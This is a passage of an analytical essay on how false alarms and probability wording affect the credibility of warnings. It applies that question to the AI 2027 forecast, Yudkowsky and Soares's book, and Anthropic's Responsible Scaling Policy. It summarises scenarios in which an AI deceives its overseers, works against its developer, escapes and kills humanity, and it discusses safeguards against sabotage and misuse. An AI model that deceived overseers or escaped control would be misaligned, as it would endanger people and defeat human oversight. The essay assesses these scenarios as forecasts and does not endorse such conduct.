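An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researcher decides how many false alarms each person gets. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students at the University of Washington to manage a company that salts roads in winter. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the fullest account and analyses the decisions of 354 students.

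Each student made decisions for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. By the rule for tornado shelters, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%. Most students also received advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salt. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The missed nights and the cost of obeying in the table are calculated from his figures.

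| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Cost of always obeying it | Students' average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Students whose aid gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations trusted the forecasts less than those whose aid gave 29 in 45, by about a third of a standard deviation. The first group was also less likely to follow the advice and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate in size and believed it was the first significant cry-wolf effect found in a controlled experiment on weather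 decisions.

Trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Students rated the aid with the fewest false alarms as the most trustworthy, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and following it would have cost $14,000 more than following the aid they trusted least. Their behaviour was more sensible than their ratings, since they followed the 20% and 30% aids more closely than the aids at either extreme. A warner who cares only about being trusted may therefore be tempted to warn too rarely.

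LeClerc also showed some of the students the probability of freezing next to the advice. Among those with the 20% aid, this raised average trust from 2.42 to 2.83 (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), and they followed the advice more and made better decisions. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability had no significant effect on trust, on how much students followed the advice, or on the quality of their decisions. Telling people how uncertain a warning was helped more than giving them fewer warnings. The students had only a few dollars at stake, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to tornado warnings.

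Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar advantage for probabilities in a more abstract game. Eight groups of 30 students played 100 rounds for money. In each round, a player could pay a fixed price for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied by round and averaged 50%. For half the groups, protection cost 75 tokens, so their best strategy was to pay only when the chance of loss reached 75%. Some players saw the chance of loss in each round, some received simple advice to pay or not to pay, some got both, and some got neither.

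Flat advice, given without probabilities, worked better when it told people to carry on as usual, but probabilities were better at persuading them to break the habit when they should. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of a flat warning, which makes each false alarm look like a mistake. Players became reluctant to heed flat warnings in the expensive version even though at most a quarter of them should have been false, a far lower rate than tornado forecasters have. Giving both the probability and the advice captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining in general terms how the advice was worked out, instead of giving the probabilities, did little good.

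Missed events also affect how people respond to forecasts. In a 2023 experiment described by the magazine Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two co-authors gave online participants ten seasonal forecasts in a row and points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Participants whose forecasts were prone to false alarms lost faith in the forecaster and spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons also lost faith, but they spent more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer trusted predictions of safety.

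### Words and numbers

These experiments added probabilities to advice over many rounds, so people could see that a "30% chance" came true about three times in ten. But a forecast of catastrophe usually has only one outcome. Several psychologists have tested how a forecast's wording affects the forecaster's credibility after a single unexpected outcome.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark ran three online experiments, with 291, 243 and 246 people, for *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In the first, a volcanologist said lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, gave a "20% likelihood" that it would, or gave both the word and the number, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's expertise and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone that far, and rated them again. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but least after giving only the number and most after giving only the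 word. People who read "unlikely (20% likelihood)" judged the forecast much like those who read only the word, but people judged it more favorably when the number came first.

In the later experiments, which concerned floods and forest fires, forecasters lost about as much credibility after "10–30% likelihood" as after "20% likelihood". Narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. A forecaster can therefore admit to being unsure of the probability without losing more credibility. Although the choice between a number and a word affected what participants thought of the expert, it made no difference to whether they would evacuate a city the next time or how much they would pay for insurance.

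Those experiments covered only unlikely events that happened. An earlier study by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, had included a "likely" event that did not happen, and in that case using numbers did not protect credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested likely and unlikely events that did or did not happen, in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. A financial adviser said that a share was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants learned whether it had risen and then judged the adviser.

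| Forecast | What happened | Which wording left the adviser more credible | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The share rose | The number | 0.96, then 0.80 |
| Low probability | The share did not rise | The word | 0.80, then 0.46 |
| High probability | The share rose | Neither | No significant difference |
| High probability | The share did not rise | Neither | No significant difference |

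Collins and Mandel therefore replicated the advantage of numbers, but only in the case where Jenkins and colleagues had found it. They argue that people hear advice in a forecast. "Unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that the share won't rise, and sounds like a recommendation against buying it. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will rise, and the advice is less clear. "Unlikely" then looks like bad advice if the share rises and good advice if it doesn't. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like a recommendation to buy, so the wording matters little. In the second experiment, participants judged the adviser mainly by whether clear advice had turned out well. After accounting for that, Collins and Mandel found almost no further connection between the forecast's numerical accuracy and credibility.

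These experiments give little reason to hope that a number will protect a forecast of catastrophe when its date passes without one, because numbers helped only when an improbable event happened. Someone who said that disaster was "likely" by 2030 and someone who said "70%" would probably lose about the same amount of credibility. A forecaster who said "20%" should lose little under Bayes' rule, but in these experiments would look worse than one who had said "unlikely". No one has shown that people judge a warning of disaster in the same way as a share tip, and all the outcomes in the experiments were imaginary.

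Forecasters still have a good reason to give the number. Participants in Collins and Mandel's study took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, and "likely" to mean 63%. Listeners who hear the two words so similarly can't tell whether a forecaster expects disaster, and can't check the forecast afterwards. Collins and Mandel suggest giving the forecast as a number and arguing for any action separately.

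### How far the comparison goes

Even in a county with only two or three tornado warnings a year, residents hear dozens over a lifetime and know within the hour whether each one was right, so they can learn how reliable the warnings are. A person may also hear many forecasts of global catastrophe, but these come from different forecasters and the dates are often decades away, so nobody can learn one forecaster's record in the same way.

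About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States in an average year, and those of 27 April 2011 killed 252 people in Alabama. A resident who has sat through ten false alarms may also have seen the ruins of a nearby town. Rode pointed out that forecasts of human extinction can have no observed successes to offset their failures.

Sheltering from a tornado is a small burden for each person. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion, which is less than an hour a year per person. Halting the development of a major technology would cost far more and last much longer. If the possible loss is great enough, the precaution may still be worthwhile at a probability of 1%. But warnings issued at that probability would be false 99 times in 100, and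 the public would have to tolerate them without ever seeing one come true.

These differences suggest that a warning of catastrophe would lose its audience faster than a tornado warning does, but there are two reasons for doubt. The first is that people tire of alarms that repeatedly interrupt them, and a forecast for 2040 doesn't interrupt anyone. The second is that the audience that matters is often a government or a company, which may have a written plan and staff assigned to follow it. The tornado surveys covered households and most of the cry-wolf experiments used students, so both are weak evidence about governments and companies. Professionals can tire of false alarms too, though. Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms in intensive care units can wear nurses down and put patients at greater risk.

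A dam above Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, offers a closer parallel, because its failure would be a disaster no resident has seen. According to Nautilus, the dam's siren sounded by mistake eight times in four years, starting in July 2020. The first time, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and cars jammed the roads out of town. During later alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site in the hills and found that "nobody's coming up", but the head of the local senior centre said the alarms had left her staff better prepared. A crew working on the warning system set off at least the first alarm by accident, so that alarm was no evidence that the dam was any safer.

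## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Someone who hears a forecast about AI may have to wait years to learn whether it was right, whereas the people of Carnation could find out within hours whether their dam had failed. A forecaster can make the wait more informative by describing what should happen along the way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did this in unusual detail in *AI 2027*, and they have since revised their dates several times, first later and then earlier. Because 2027 does not begin until next month, nobody can yet say whether they were right about it. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published five months after *AI 2027*, names no year.

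### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He had made his name with a 2021 blog post that forecast events through 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right, with exceptions including a predicted rise in AI propaganda that never came and US limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022. For AI 2027, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

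*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of AI to help build the next. It tracks the resulting speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes three weeks' worth of algorithmic progress in one week. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growing computing power, which AI systems can't speed up in the same way. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

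| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps automate coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does any coding job in AI research better than the best human coder (a "superhuman coder") | 4 |
| August to September 2027 | Does the same for all the mental work of AI research (a "superhuman AI researcher") | 25, then 50 |
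| December 2027 | Is much better than the best human at every mental task ("superintelligence") | Not given |

In the AI 2027 scenario, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that its latest AI is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they replace it with systems that people can oversee, and humanity survives with a few executives and officials in charge. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes this second ending as "utopia (sort of)".

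The year in the title of AI 2027 is when superintelligence arrives. The catastrophe comes about three years later, and in only one of the two endings. Alexander likewise wrote in his announcement that a hostile AI might move against people as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

### Mode and median

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of happening, and the modal year is the single most likely year. The two can differ when much of the probability falls in the first few years and the rest is spread over a long period afterward. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 15% during 2028 and 10% during 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The modal year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster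 gives a 75% chance that 2027 will end without superhuman AI.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when he started the first draft in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By the time the scenario came out, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

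Alexander was candid, but he was writing on his own blog. In the scenario itself, the authors called the story their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They stressed their uncertainty in several places, but did not add a note about modes and medians to the introduction until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. A reader who had seen the title and opening page could reasonably have thought the authors expected superintelligence in 2027.

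The story was also bound to be wrong in its details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big questions, but had to fill in particulars they knew were improbable. He put the chance that an AI would end up with the goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Nineteen months of revisions

The table follows the two authors' medians for AGI.

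| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to their statistical model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | AI was completing much longer coding tasks |
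| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New ways of estimating when AI will automate coding |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) | | An outside estimate of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

The new model came out on 31 December 2025, and the press treated it as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Kokotajlo had never predicted that humanity would end in 2027, since even in the race ending people live until 2030.

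The 27 January correction by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague identified two further mistakes. Several newspapers had compared the old modal year with the new model's result when every input is set to its median, though these are different kinds of number. Several had also mistaken Lifland's more cautious settings, shown on the project's website, for Kokotajlo's view. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project reported that it had contacted every publication and that only one had replied, denying any error.

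The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, though. Kokotajlo's median had slipped by about two and a half years in nine months. The AI 2027 team also conceded that comparing the old and new forecasts was "tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode prominently. From 2018 to 2022, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022, so his forecasts over the longer period don't look like a series of postponements.

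Two weeks later, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. They estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, averaged the results across categories such as revenue and computing power, and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario begins in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff fills 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 to 33 months become 32 to 51, so the takeoff would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. They thought it would probably start somewhat later, because growth in computing power and in the number of researchers was likely to slow.

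In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for full coding automation earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They define full automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

Their main evidence was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that it doubled every 5.5 months, and they now estimate 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6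 had impressed him. That change rests on his judgement alone, and much of the forecast date depends on numbers like this that nobody can measure.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and found that reality was now moving at 70–90% of its pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies in mid-2026, but this had not happened, and the public cared less about AI than predicted.

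They also clarified what their dates mean. The project's supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for obstacles such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that nobody would intervene. From August on, all the dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the forecast if governments or companies deliberately hold AI back.

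The condition is reasonable, particularly for people who want a slowdown. But a forecaster whose date has passed can nearly always find a condition that wasn't met, one of the defences Tetlock heard from his experts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would be easier to hold to account if they said now how much of a slowdown would mean their dates no longer apply.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors expected one in 2027, unless someone substantially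 slowed development. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

The evidence is important, but it comes from one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. The authors extrapolated from it using several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They acknowledged that their own model had done badly. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the baseline, and warned against any plan that would fail if it took longer.

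Forecasters should revise their dates in both directions as evidence comes in, and should do so before the deadline rather than after it. Kokotajlo and Lifland did both, unlike Leland Jensen in Montana or, for the most part, Paul Ehrlich. But a forecast that moves later by two and a half years and then earlier by at least as much within twenty months was never very precise, so readers would do better to remember the range of dates than any single year.

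### Ridicule and grading

Putting a year in the title exposes a forecast to ridicule when that year passes. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic already looks forward to "sipping eggnog and gloating" at Christmas 2027. A missed date can also damage warnings on other subjects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns that AI could destroy humanity, once predicted that it would soon outperform radiologists and said hospitals should stop training them. He has since admitted that he was wrong about the jobs, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses the mistake against warnings about AI in general. Hinton's error about hospital staffing has very little bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

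Kokotajlo and his co-authors had anticipated some of this. They wrote that "sticking our necks out" would let people see years later who had been right, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. This prompted the critic with the eggnog to publish predictions of his own, because he realised that his gloating wouldn't count without them. He expects that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Both sides have now published their predictions, which Ehrlich and Simon both did only once.

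The specific predictions in AI 2027 also let its authors find mistakes that a vaguer forecast would have hidden. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model scored 74.5%. It expected rival American companies to trail the leader by three to nine months, but the gap was two months at most. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 66% as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

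The forecasters graded themselves but seem not to have chosen a flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions would have raised the February grade from about 65% to 75% or more, but they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

The story is harder to grade than the numbers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, was the most sceptical participant, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecaster found the parallels with real events unnerving and moved to 2031. In one close parallel, the story's AI is trained to write code and becomes a good hacker as a side effect. Anthropic reported the same thing in April 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release.

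Other matches are loose. In the story, the government's security rules push employees who sympathise with AI safety out of OpenBrain. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon labelling the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A reader this lenient can match real events to almost any story, as Jensen did when he decided that reporters' telephone calls fulfilled a verse about an angel. The forecaster admits that he can't measure how many details were right or how close they came.

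The best evidence that AI 2027 was not simply alarmist comes from comparing it with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well.

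The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

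Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he checked. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

The pattern was weaker in 2025. In a survey of forecasters about that year, the typical respondent expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents underestimated revenue by half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because they had overshot. Most of the forecasters Todd checked also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

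### Capability and catastrophe

This grading covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how much money it makes, but it doesn't test whether a superintelligence would turn on people. Someone could accept every date in the scenario and still expect the slowdown ending, or reject both endings. Todd's results are good reason to take Kokotajlo's dates for AI research seriously, but they add little to the case that the research will end in disaster.

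The project has put far more work into the first question than the second. A reader of the January correction asked how the project's estimate of the chance of doom had changed. The respondent wrote, "I don't really track p(doom) that closely", compared with timelines and takeoff speed, and said that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out.

Other forecasters do put dates on the catastrophe itself. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027 but calls this unlikely. He also distinguishes that point from a visible takeover and from everyone's death, which could each happen in a different year. If humanity had passed that point in 2027, people alive on 1 January 2028 might wrongly conclude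 that the warning had failed.

If superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027, how much credibility AI 2027's authors should lose depends on which of their forecasts is being judged. A hypothetical forecaster might consider 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI but give it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, while a rival gives it 5%. A listener who found them equally believable should lower their belief in the forecaster from 50% to 44% after a miss. In November 2026, AI 2027's authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027. If that means 60%, a miss should lower the listener's belief from 50% to 30%. A miss would have done little damage to the authors' credibility under their original forecast, but it would do much more under the newer one.

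### A warning without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim to know how a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would end, but not how it would go or when it would start, because the outcome is easier to predict. A beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can likewise be sure of losing without being able to say which moves will do it. They point out that inventors and scientists have often been right that a technology was possible but badly wrong about when it would arrive. The book includes an illustrative story, set in the near future but in no specified year, about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and destroys humanity.

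Both groups think companies should stop racing to build superintelligence. A reader of the January correction suggested that they differ mainly over whether anyone can make one safe. Kokotajlo's side has some hope that an honest AI with roughly human research ability could help solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a catch-22, because people would have to trust the AI before they knew how to make a trustworthy one. The project replied that this seemed a reasonable summary.

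The book's full claim is narrower than its title. It covers only a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and anything like the current understanding of AI. This condition makes the claim more plausible but also harder to disprove. If somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, a defender could say the techniques must have changed too much for the claim to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent that argument by saying beforehand which advances would count as a large enough change.

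Without such an escape, survival would be strong evidence against their theory. Suppose their account gives a 95% chance that everyone dies once a superintelligence exists, and a rival account gives 20%. A listener who began with 50% confidence in their account should drop to about 6% after seeing people survive. That is a larger drop than a single missed date would cause in any of the examples so far. But the listener can't make this update until someone has built a superintelligence.

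Evidence against the premises could come sooner. The argument depends on the claim that developers grow an AI by training it and can't reliably choose its goals. It would be much weaker if researchers learned to read a model's goals and showed that the method still worked as models became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with weaker AI may not carry over. A method that works on AI too weak to overpower anyone must also work the first time an AI is strong enough to do so, because there would be no second attempt. Engineers who launch space probes face a similar problem, since some faults appear only after the probe is out of reach.

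This is a coherent reply to the demand by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu for predictions about earlier systems, but the more Yudkowsky and Soares discount reassuring evidence from weaker AI, the less they can rely on alarming evidence from it. The superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* would be a useful test because the result could come while people are still alive to see it. If one arrives and helps to build successors that outsiders can verify are safe, that should count against the book. If it deceives its overseers, as OpenBrain's does, that should count in the book's favour.

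Nobody could survive to see the book's prediction of extinction confirmed, and the same is true of the race ending in *AI 2027*. That is a reason to decide what to do without waiting for confirmation, but it doesn't make either prediction less likely to be correct.

It also makes betting awkward, because a winner who predicted extinction can't collect. In 2017, Yudkowsky and the American economist Bryan Caplan therefore agreed a bet in which the payout came first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet does give Yudkowsky a dated forecast, but it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is by then. Doubling over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone with only modest fears about AI might accept the money as a loan.

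A quiet 2027 would not contradict anything in the book, but the public may not see it that way. A writer for Understanding AI who took part in one of Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises and heard Soares speak at the same conference described both men as "AGI-pilled". People who group the two together may hold Kokotajlo's date against Soares, who never gave one.

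## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic could choose whether to keep its promises, whereas Kokotajlo and Soares have little control over whether their forecasts come true. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. In such a framework, a developer of the most capable AI models sets triggers and safeguards for severe risks. In 2025 Anthropic acted on one of the policy's triggers, and in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause. Less than nine months later, it said it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

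### The 2023 promise

Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards.

| Level | Models it covered | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, but are unreliable or no more useful than a search engine | Training to refuse harmful requests, published test results, basic security |
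| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited degree | Much stronger security, and no release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

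In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. To find out in time, it had to test its models at least every three months. The tests also needed a margin, so that Anthropic would be warned well before further training produced a model with the dangerous ability.

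Anthropic also hoped that the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards sooner and that other companies would copy it. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic planned to show governments the evidence and press them to act. It already recognised that some later safeguards, such as keeping state-backed attackers from misusing a model, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. It hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

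### Changes before the first test

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small breaches, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its log of updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the promised margin. Outsiders know about these lapses because the company reported them, which is to its credit, but it dealt with two of them partly by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0, published the same month, allowed six months between rounds of tests and no longer fixed the size of the margin.

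The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other changes in those years. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help originally triggered ASL-3 safeguards, but from version 2.0 it triggered only more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that had reached the level below. That version also added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

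Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic specified tests in advance, and a model's results on them decided its level. Under the new version, the company had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and could not treat it as safe merely because nobody had proved it dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. It said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

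Anthropic came to use "cannot rule it out" as its trigger in practice because it was in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. By 2026, its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which did not settle whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

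A precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even when the danger is unlikely, as with sheltering from a tornado. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. They include stricter security, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Treating every unresolved threshold as crossed would be much harder if the required response were to stop training.

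Because the activation required little sacrifice, it should also raise a listener's trust less. In the earlier example, a kept promise raised belief in the promiser's sincerity from 50% to 75%. If the promise is so easy to keep that an insincere company would keep it 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a sincere one, belief rises only to 53%.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that someone wanting a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company that can adjust its safeguards a week before they fall due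 partly decides for itself what it has to meet.

Safeguards can also fail after a company has put them in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed that summer that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Nobody seems to have decided to break the promise, but the protection during that time was weaker than Anthropic believed.

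### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

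| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI significantly helps expert-backed teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against all but the strongest states |
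| AI has enough access and independence to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour | A strong argument that neither outsiders, nor staff up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

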